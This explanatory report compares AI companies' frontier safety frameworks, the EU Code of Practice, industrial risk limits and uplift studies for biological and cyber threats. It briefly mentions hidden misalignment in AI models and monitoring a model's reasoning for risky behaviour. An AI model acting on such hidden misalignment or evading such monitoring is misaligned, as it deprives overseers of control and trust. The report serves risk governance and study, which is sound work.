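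Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model above the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to plan for.

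OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in three categories.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps novices to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
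| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

A model rated High makes an existing kind of danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of danger, so the safeguards must also be in place during development. A model rated High for self-improvement requires only stronger security.

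Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for automated AI research. If automation tripled the speed of AI progress, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed threshold for the Critical level, which requires a fivefold increase. OpenAI could still reach that level if it had a superhuman AI researcher.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses "critical capability levels" as its main tiers. At these levels, a model could pose severe risks if the company took no further measures. The September 2025 version covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for manipulation, because OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and moved it to other policies.

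Google DeepMind (2025) says, in a post it updated in April 2026, that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The update added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, considers these levels an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

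### Biological weapons in each framework

The three companies agree fairly closely on when a model first becomes dangerous in biology but disagree on what should happen later. The table uses the wording of Google DeepMind's September 2025 version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help at the first line | People with a basic technical background | People with a basic relevant technical background | Groups with low to medium resources |
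| What the help makes possible | Making or obtaining a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and using it | Creating a known threat | More expected harm, on a severe scale |
| What crossing it triggers | Filters on requests and answers, controlled access, and security against theft | Security during development, and safeguards against misuse before release | Tighter security, and a safety case that company reviewers must approve before general release |
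| Higher line | Replacing a rare specialist on a well-funded team | Enabling an expert to create a new threat, or automating the whole process | No separate level |
| What crossing it triggers | At least the same protections, applied to more kinds of request | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Not applicable |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

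Small differences in wording could put the same model in different tiers. Anthropic's lower threshold covers the whole path from obtaining a weapon to using it. OpenAI's requires only that the model help to create one, so a model that helped only with laboratory work could reach OpenAI's threshold first. A system that could produce a known agent from start to finish without human help would be at OpenAI's highest level but would cross only Anthropic's lower threshold, since Anthropic's higher one is for new weapons.

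Anthropic's higher threshold describes the people involved in unusual detail. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. The model replaces a specialist who is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, and the resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. OpenAI asks whether the model can enable "an expert", and doesn't describe a team or a budget. These descriptions help testers decide whom to recruit for a study, but few studies could include enough such people to give a precise result.

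A fixed baseline prevents danger from growing unnoticed in small steps. OpenAI measures its first biological line against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests the AI models of 2023 as the comparison for its higher line. If a novice with the tools of 2021 had a 1% chance of success, and four models in a row each raised that chance by half, the fourth would give the novice a chance of about 5%. A company that compared each new model only with the last one might never find a large increase.

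The companies differ most at the higher threshold. OpenAI's written policy requires it to stop developing a model that can enable an expert to create a new biological threat until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Anthropic would extend its existing protections, look for the most worrying routes to an attack, and share recommendations with policymakers. It thinks the industry as a whole should protect such models well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, roughly level 4 on a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

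### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI's rule has been tested once in practice, in cybersecurity rather than biology. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It moved higher-risk work to isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor its written reasoning for signs of risky behaviour. It also paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter security requirements, but continued other work on the model.

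On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released it publicly as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

The threshold clearly had an effect, because OpenAI changed how it handled the model before it was sure of the classification. But "halt further development" turned out to be milder than it sounds, because OpenAI decides which safeguards meet the Critical standard, and a halt can be as short as the time it needs to specify and implement them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had also expected to update the document before any model became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported about two weeks before the release that the company was still working on the new version.

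A competitor's behaviour can also change what a tier requires. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the company's risk assessments. If the risk that competitors already pose is a major part of the argument for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the assessment.

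Both rules rest on marginal risk. The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because a company does little good by withholding a model if an equally dangerous one is freely available. It is less reassuring across an industry, because each company can point to the others as justification. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival slows a decline in standards without ruling it out, since two companies can take turns being slightly more protective while both lower their standards.

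### What the EU Code requires of these tiers

A developer can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes. The EU's Code of Practice applies the same idea but is closer to a legal duty, because signatories use it to comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter sets out how signatories should decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable.

For each identified risk, the signatory must define tiers based on what the model can do. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a developer could place its newest model in the top tier and have no further threshold to monitor. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that every signatory must consider, which include harmful manipulation. For other risks, the signatory can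 use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The signatory must also leave a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of what it can do, or that people will get around the safeguards. For example, a developer that believed a model became dangerous at a score of 70 on some test might treat any score above 60 as dangerous. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but gives no figure.

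Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before continuing, and where necessary restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it. The rule has no exception for signatories racing less careful competitors, so it is stricter on paper than Anthropic's current policy.

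However, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires it to describe how it will use its tiers and to justify why they keep the risk acceptable, but sets no limit itself. Two companies could set very different limits and both comply, if each could defend its choice to the Commission. The strictness of the duty to stop therefore depends on the provider's limit and the Commission's willingness to challenge it.

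The companies handle these legal duties partly outside their main frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no tier for manipulation, although the Code requires one. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. Anthropic also uses separate documents where the law requires more than its policy covers. Readers may therefore need to compare several documents to learn what a company has promised.

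### How the frameworks score as risk management

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage AI risk, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on how safety-critical industries manage risk. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

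The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic highest and OpenAI second at 33%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect measures that no company took. Companies most often lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

OpenAI scored 16% on setting a risk tolerance, which means stating how much risk the company will accept. A complete tolerance needs both a severity and a likelihood. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't specify how likely such harm must be for the company to refuse to release a model. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a company could call a safeguard sufficient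 whether it stops 90% of dangerous requests or 99.9%, and the first lets through a hundred times as many.

These scores measure the quality of the documents, not the safety of the models. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions it never describes. The criteria also rest on the assumption that AI developers should state their tolerance in numbers, as other industries do, and many developers dispute this. OpenAI's 16% is good evidence that the company hasn't stated a tolerance, but it doesn't show whether the company should. The assessment predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so Anthropic's score may be out of date.

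### The tolerance that capability levels leave unstated

The main objection to capability tiers is that each one implies an unwritten tolerance for risk. A developer that releases a model just below the threshold with lighter safeguards has accepted whatever danger that model adds.

In an invented example, 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. That gives 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years. A model slightly below the threshold raises each person's chance to 4 in 10,000, which gives 0.08 successes a year, or one every 12 or 13 years. If only 20 people a year tried, the same model would raise the rate from one success in 500 years to one in 125. A society might accept the second risk but refuse the first, and a threshold based only on the model's ability can't distinguish between them.

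Safeguards have the same problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the company needs, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" comes closer to describing risk, since expected harm means likelihood multiplied by severity, but the company gives no number for it.

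When companies don't state how much risk they will tolerate, they are hard to compare and their choices are hard to dispute. A voter or a regulator could object to a one in a thousand chance of a pandemic each year, but would find it much harder to object to a promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because the company can always reply that it has done so.

Defenders of capability tiers reply that developers can test a model's abilities now but can't yet measure the probability of harm. A laboratory study can show whether novices do better with a model's help, but nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, how many the police would catch first, or how well the remaining plans would work. Estimates of the probability could differ by a factor of a hundred. A threshold based on such an estimate might look rigorous but give less protection than a plain description of what the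 model must not be able to do.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it wants to build safety cases like those in other dangerous industries. But it says each new level of AI ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the standards of rigour in aviation or nuclear power.

Capability is still easier to measure than probability, but the advantage has shrunk as models have improved. Developers could once rule out dangerous abilities with simple tests that the models plainly failed. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It now says it can't specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI likewise first found that it couldn't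 rule out the Critical level for Astra. Expert judgment now plays a large part in assessing both capability and probability.

The reply is a good argument against using an estimated probability as the only trigger for safeguards, but the objection doesn't require that. A company can still say how much risk it is prepared to accept, because that is a decision about values and requires no measurement. For example, a developer could state that it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a severe harm, admit that its estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, and keep using capability tests to decide when to act. Outsiders could then ask whether the thresholds and safeguards plausibly fit the stated limit.

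Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. It publishes reports every three to six months assessing the risk that remains after safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify it. It has also promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. This is more open than just stating that a model is below a threshold. But the reports mostly cover models already in use, and the policy sets no overall limit on risk in advance.

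The verdicts can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August uses its headings to describe one kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and the company's safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and another a 0.1% chance, and many people would accept only the smaller chance of a catastrophe.

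## Thresholds stated as a probability of harm

Developers that want to state how much risk they accept can look to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have for decades set risk thresholds, or limits on how likely a given harm may be. AI has hardly any such thresholds. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. California's law specifies how many deaths make a catastrophe but sets no limit on how likely one may be.

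Companies mostly avoid probabilities too, as the previous section showed, though a few of their thresholds for cyberattacks contain other numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from three companies. Magic's threshold is met when a model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, and Meta's refers to software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI's first framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity, but a later version dropped the figure. These numbers describe what a model can do for an attacker, not how likely an attack is.

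### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion (10^-9) per flight-hour. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) converts this to one catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. At that rate, a fleet with 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times would have one such failure about every 11 years.

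The UK's nuclear regulator considers the risk that a plant will kill a member of the public "unacceptable" above 10^-4 (1 in 10,000) a year and "broadly acceptable" below 10^-6 (1 in a million), according to Koessler and colleagues' review of limits across several industries.

Between the two lines, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The principle comes from a 1974 British safety law, and the US aerospace industry and international shipping have since adopted it.

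Suppose an accident that would kill 1,000 people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and a new safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save an average of 0.005 lives a year. If the regulator values a life at $10 million, the benefit is worth $50,000 a year. If it also considers a cost grossly disproportionate when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the operator must install the safeguard unless it costs more than $500,000 a year.

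Critics call ALARP vague. In the example, the answer depends on the value of a life and the meaning of "grossly", and ALARP doesn't define either. Others complain that it makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation. Its advantage is that cost matters only within the band, so an operator can't argue that a risk above the upper line is acceptable because reducing it would be expensive.

### Frequency against number of deaths

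Many regulators treat one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. They therefore set separate limits for individual risk (the chance that a particular person dies) and societal risk (the chance that a single event kills many people).

Societal risk is often shown on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N people or more. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, because larger disasters have to be rarer. An analyst plots a plant's estimated risk on the diagram and checks whether any part of it lies above the line. If there are two limit lines, the ALARP band is the area between them.

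The slope reflects how much worse the regulator considers large disasters than small ones. If the permitted frequency fell tenfold each time the number of deaths rose tenfold, the average number of deaths a year would be the same for large and small accidents. The Dutch limit for nuclear plants is steeper, at 10^-5/N² a year for an accident that kills 10 × N people.

| Deaths in one accident | Permitted chance a year | Average deaths a year at the limit |
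|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-5 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 10^-7 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 10^-9 | 0.000001 |

Under this rule, an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times rarer.

### Borrowing a limit for an AI model

Suppose a new AI model adds a 10^-4 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on events of this size, including those for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK and for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The Dutch figure below comes from the formula above.

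| Limit for an event with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable above | The model's risk compared with this line |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 10^-4 a year | Exactly at the line |
| Netherlands, nuclear plants | 10^-9 a year | 100,000 times too high |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 10^-9 a year | 100,000 times too high |

Both countries also have a lower threshold, below which the risk is acceptable. The model's risk is 100 times the UK's lower threshold (10^-6) and ten million times Switzerland's (10^-11).

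The result changes again with a limit on individual risk. The model causes 0.1 deaths a year on average. Spread evenly over a country of 70 million people, that gives each person about a 1.4 × 10^-9 chance of dying from it in a given year. Many regulators use an individual limit of 10^-6, which is about 700 times higher than the risk from the model.

So a company that wanted to release the model and a regulator that wanted to stop it could each cite a respectable precedent. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use the same limit of 10^-6 for individuals. Limits on societal risk vary far more. A borrowed limit reflects someone else's judgment about what an activity is worth and who should bear its risks, and that judgment may not suit AI. Precedents can still show which choices a regulator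 has to make.

### Why scope changes the number

Some of the gap between the British and Swiss figures may come from differences in what each limit covers. If one limit applied to a single installation and another to a whole country's transport network, the first would need to be much stricter to give the public the same protection.

US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 × 10^-6 for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and the pressure wave from an explosion. To simplify licensing, the US replaced these with a single limit of 10^-4 for all three combined, which is only slightly more than the old total of 90 × 10^-6. Applying the new limit to debris alone would allow over three times the old risk from debris.

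The same applies to a model with several dangerous abilities. If a regulator allows a total risk of 10^-4 a year and a developer divides it equally among the four risks that the EU Code requires developers to consider, the limit for each is 2.5 × 10^-5. If the regulator instead allows 10^-4 for each risk, the total could reach 4 × 10^-4.

A limit also needs a unit of time or use. Aviation uses flight-hours and the nuclear industry uses reactor-years. If a regulator applied aviation's 10^-9 to each conversation with a chatbot, a service with a billion conversations a day could cause an average of one catastrophe a day and stay within the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months might suit AI companies, since it matches their business cycle. But a terrorist group could take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, and the deaths would then fall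 outside the period.

The US nuclear regulator considers people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk. An AI model's users and victims can be anywhere, so a risk limit for AI would probably have to cover the whole world.

The regulator must also say which consequences count. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit that covers only direct effects, such as harm to users or harm by criminals who use the model, and so excludes job losses caused by AI. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that the model causes and state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

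### Several companies with an allowance each

A limit on each company's risk doesn't limit the total risk. Caputo and colleagues point out that scholars often examine one company's risk management at a time, while society accepts the risk from all of them together.

If each of the 5 to 15 companies that the EU Code was drafted for had its own limit of 10^-4 a year for an event with 1,000 deaths, and reached it, the combined risk would be between 5 × 10^-4 and 1.5 × 10^-3 a year. With 15 companies, that is one such event about every 670 years, or a chance of about 1.5% in a decade. This total would be 15 times the UK's threshold for unacceptable risk in transport, even though each company was within its limit.

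Adding the risks together can overstate the total. If the same attacker could use any of 15 models, the fifteenth might add little, and a plain sum would count one attack many times. But 15 models also give an attacker 15 chances to find one with weak safeguards. A regulator could instead set a total for the whole industry and divide it, so that ten companies would get 10^-5 each under a total of 10^-4. It would then have to decide whose share to cut when an eleventh company arrived. Caputo and colleagues want companies to estimate risk in more standard ways, partly so that governments can see how much each contributes.

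The problem recurs inside a single company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers tend to judge each risk separately and often don't say how to combine them. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable. Some industries allow a reduction in one risk to compensate for an increase in another. That is easier to defend when both risks are deaths in accidents than when one is a pandemic and the other is a loss of privacy.

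### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues' proposal to use risk estimates in setting capability thresholds, which the first section mentioned, has three steps:

1. Set the risk threshold, such as the most that a model may add to the yearly chance of a biological attack.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the routes from the AI model's abilities to the harm, including what attackers and defenders do along the way. Since nobody can list every route, developers could start with a few important scenarios.
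3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold without more safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. The risk model also helps to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

In the previous section's invented example, 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most one success per century, or 0.01 a year. The model may then raise each person's chance by at most 0.01/200, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000.

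Suppose also that an attack has five equally difficult stages. Without AI, an attacker completes each stage about 15.8% of the time, because 0.158^5 is roughly 1 in 10,000. An overall success rate of 1.5 in 10,000 corresponds to about 17.2% per stage. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which novices using the model complete a typical stage about 17.2% of the time.

This threshold is very hard to test because, by the usual statistical standards, a study would need roughly 12,000 people in each group to detect such a small difference reliably. If only 20 people a year attempted an attack, the model could raise the success rate for each stage to about 22.7% without exceeding the risk threshold, and a study would need only about 500 people per group. The same risk threshold therefore gives quite different capability thresholds depending on how many people attempt an attack, which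 an AI company has no good way of finding out. Koessler and colleagues note that governments hold intelligence about malicious groups, while companies know what their models can do and how people use them.

The derivation is useful even when the answer is imprecise. Developers have to state which facts their threshold depends on, and they can compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Otherwise, a company could set a strict threshold for biological risks and a lax one for cyberattacks without noticing.

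American nuclear regulators already use risk limits in a similar way, to decide which safety measures to require of plants in general. For AI, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient given its risk estimates, if it has good reasons to distrust them. It could also set a risk threshold above which it must notify its board or a regulator, or test the model more thoroughly.

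### Estimates of AI risk so far

Caputo and colleagues think numerical thresholds suit cybersecurity best, because experts know roughly how much damage attacks did before AI, organisations already report many incidents, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. Where the error ranges are too wide, they would base tiers on scenarios instead. The top tier would be a scenario that had fully come true, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. They would use capability tiers only where scenarios don't work either.

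One of the first detailed attempts is indeed about cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state groups. For each one, they estimated the damage as a product of four factors:

expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

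They first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI, using case studies and data on past attacks. They calculated an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. They then had experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular problem in a standard hacking test. Finally, they used a computer to draw random values repeatedly from the experts' ranges, which gave a range for the total damage.

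Because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large change in the damage. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, the damage would be about five times as large (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1).

Human experts are hard to recruit for this kind of work. The researchers approached 43, but only nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model answer as five different experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers.

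With the best AI models of October 2025, the estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which artificially lowered the averages. If AI could reliably solve every problem in the hacking tests, the estimated damage would rise significantly further. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios.

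The uncertainty was large. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much bigger increase in total risk than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if three factors are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower.

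The human experts weren't a reliable standard either. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the original estimate. Some experts were very confident in answers that were far from the group's average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and present the study as something for other experts to correct.

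GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simpler model for biology, which Righetti built from past cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. The model converts a test result, such as a rise in the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen, into a change in risk. This reverses the third step of the derivation, which goes from a risk to an ability.

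Jackson and colleagues also recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones that feed into it. In a network for phishing, for example, the quality of AI-written messages might affect how many people click on a link, which in turn affects the damage. When a test shows that messages have improved, the network updates the probabilities that depend on message quality. The drawback is that a network can need many estimates. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations to consider.

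### Little data and unknown routes to harm

Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main weakness of risk thresholds. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but a model of AI catastrophes can't be checked this way because the catastrophes haven't happened, and the thresholds are meant to prevent them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, describes this problem and reports that poor data makes checking difficult even in cybersecurity.

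In 1975, a large American study estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear reactor failure by breaking it down into smaller failures and assigning each a probability. AI researchers can use the same method, but it requires knowing how a system can fail. Engineers can list a reactor's parts and what happens when each one breaks, but there is no such list for a general-purpose AI model, and people keep finding new uses for it.

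Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also mislead. Suppose an attack has two steps and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each. The attack succeeds 1% of the time if the chances are independent, but it could succeed 10% of the time if one ability gets the attacker through both steps. Most current risk models assume independence, although a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the links is laborious, because ten factors have 45 pairs that might be connected.

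Routes to harm that nobody has thought of are a more serious problem for thresholds. A risk model covers only some scenarios, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. This may not matter when choosing between two safeguards, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether an AI model is safe enough. If the total is a lower bound, a total above the limit is a good reason to stop, but one below it is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

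Developers can leave a safety margin for what they have missed, though they have to guess how large it should be. Jackson and colleagues also suggest using several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models give different estimates of the total risk but all show that the same safeguard helps most, a company can act on that shared result. Matching results are less reassuring about unknown routes to harm, because all the models may leave out the same one.

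### The temptation to estimate low

A fixed limit gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates, and wide uncertainty makes those estimates easy to defend. Deriving capability thresholds in advance may help a little, because the people making the estimates are less sure what decision will follow. But they can still tell that a lower estimate will lead to a more lenient threshold.

A company could also get a convenient result through its choice of scope, for example by splitting biological risk into ten scenarios and comparing each with a limit that the regulator meant for all ten combined. Regulators would have to check such choices case by case and might need to make their own estimates, which takes expertise and money.

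Companies can give in to the same temptation when they use vague language, and it is harder to catch them. If a company predicts that a model will increase damage tenfold and nothing visible happens, the prediction was clearly wrong. A prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to disprove. Published numbers also let experts find the exact factor on which they disagree. The EU Code doesn't require numbers, though. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company may describe a systemic risk with a word such as "moderate", or give ranges for the probability and for the damage in euros.

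### Weighing lives against benefits

Setting a risk threshold means deciding how many expected deaths an activity is worth. Shipping regulators have tried to do this systematically. They calculated the ratio of deaths to benefits in aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record, and applied the same ratio to ships. They estimated the benefits from company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

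Another approach is to look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Driving is a poor guide to what people would accept from AI, because drivers benefit from the journey and can choose not to make it, while the victims of a pandemic may never have used the AI model that helped to cause it.

Caputo and colleagues think that benefits should count in principle, since blocking a useful model means losing its benefits. But it is hard to predict how much one model will help to cure cancer, and harder still to compare that benefit with deaths from terrorism. They would concentrate on harm until someone finds a better method. Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to cases where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure. One alternative they describe, which planners use for climate risks, is to test each option against many possible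 futures instead of calculating a single best answer.

The calculation fails for the most extreme harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a model with even a tiny chance of causing human extinction could never pass.

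An F/N diagram avoids the multiplication by setting a permitted frequency for each number of deaths, but the limits become absurd when the number is very large. Extended to the deaths of eight billion people, the Dutch nuclear formula permits a chance of about 1.6 × 10^-23 a year, and no developer could show that its model met such a limit. A regulator would have to choose a limit for extinction directly, and would struggle to get evidence that a model met any limit low enough to be acceptable.

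Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. Because agreeing on a number is difficult, they think the discussion should start early, while there is time to have it properly.

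## How to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold

A model's compute and purpose are fairly easy to establish, but determining whether it has crossed a capability or risk threshold requires evidence from tests. Someone then has to decide whether the test score puts the model above the threshold. This is often harder than running the test, because the tier depends on what could happen outside the conditions under which the model was tested.

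### Benchmarks, red teams and uplift studies

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Testers can run it cheaply on every new version of a model and compare the scores. In red-teaming, experts in a field such as virology work with the model at length, try to get dangerous help from it, and judge what they get. This is slower and more expensive, but the experts can follow up a worrying answer and use details too sensitive for a public benchmark.

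Raman and colleagues recommend running benchmarks first and calling in a red team only if the score suggests dangerous ability. Since they also say benchmarks lack accuracy, it makes sense to set the score that triggers a red team quite low. A false alarm wastes some of the red team's time, while a miss could put a dangerous model on the market.

Many capability thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, which neither method measures directly. Researchers measure this with an uplift study, in which they randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same tasks. One group can use a model and the internet, and the other only the internet. The uplift is the difference in their results. Meta used a similar design before it released Llama 3. Teams with and without the model wrote fictitious attack plans, and experts rated the plans at four stages of an attack.

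Two studies from February 2026 got very different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices did practical work in a laboratory. About 5.2% of those with a language model completed the whole sequence of core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with the model did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. People who used the model more didn't clearly succeed more often.

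*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much a model helped novices with biology tasks that needed only a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with a technical background and some programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Across eight benchmarks, novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with a model also scored higher than experts without one on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison.

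Both results can be right. A model can supply knowledge that a novice lacks, but pipetting and keeping cells alive take practice. A developer that looked only at the computer-based tasks might place a model in a higher tier than one that looked only at the laboratory result. The laboratory result is more relevant to a threshold about making a weapon, but it concerns models from mid-2025 and doesn't show that the much stronger models of late 2026 are below the threshold.

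### Two decision rules

An uplift study gives an estimate with a margin of error, so the developer needs a rule for comparing it with the threshold. Raman and colleagues describe two options: checking whether the mean uplift is below the threshold, or checking whether the top of its confidence interval is. A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

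Suppose that 30% of people succeed at a task with a model and 18% succeed without it, so the uplift is 12 percentage points, and that the limit is 25 points. With 50 people in each group, the usual approximation gives this interval:

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.18 × 0.82/50) ≈ 0.12 ± 0.17

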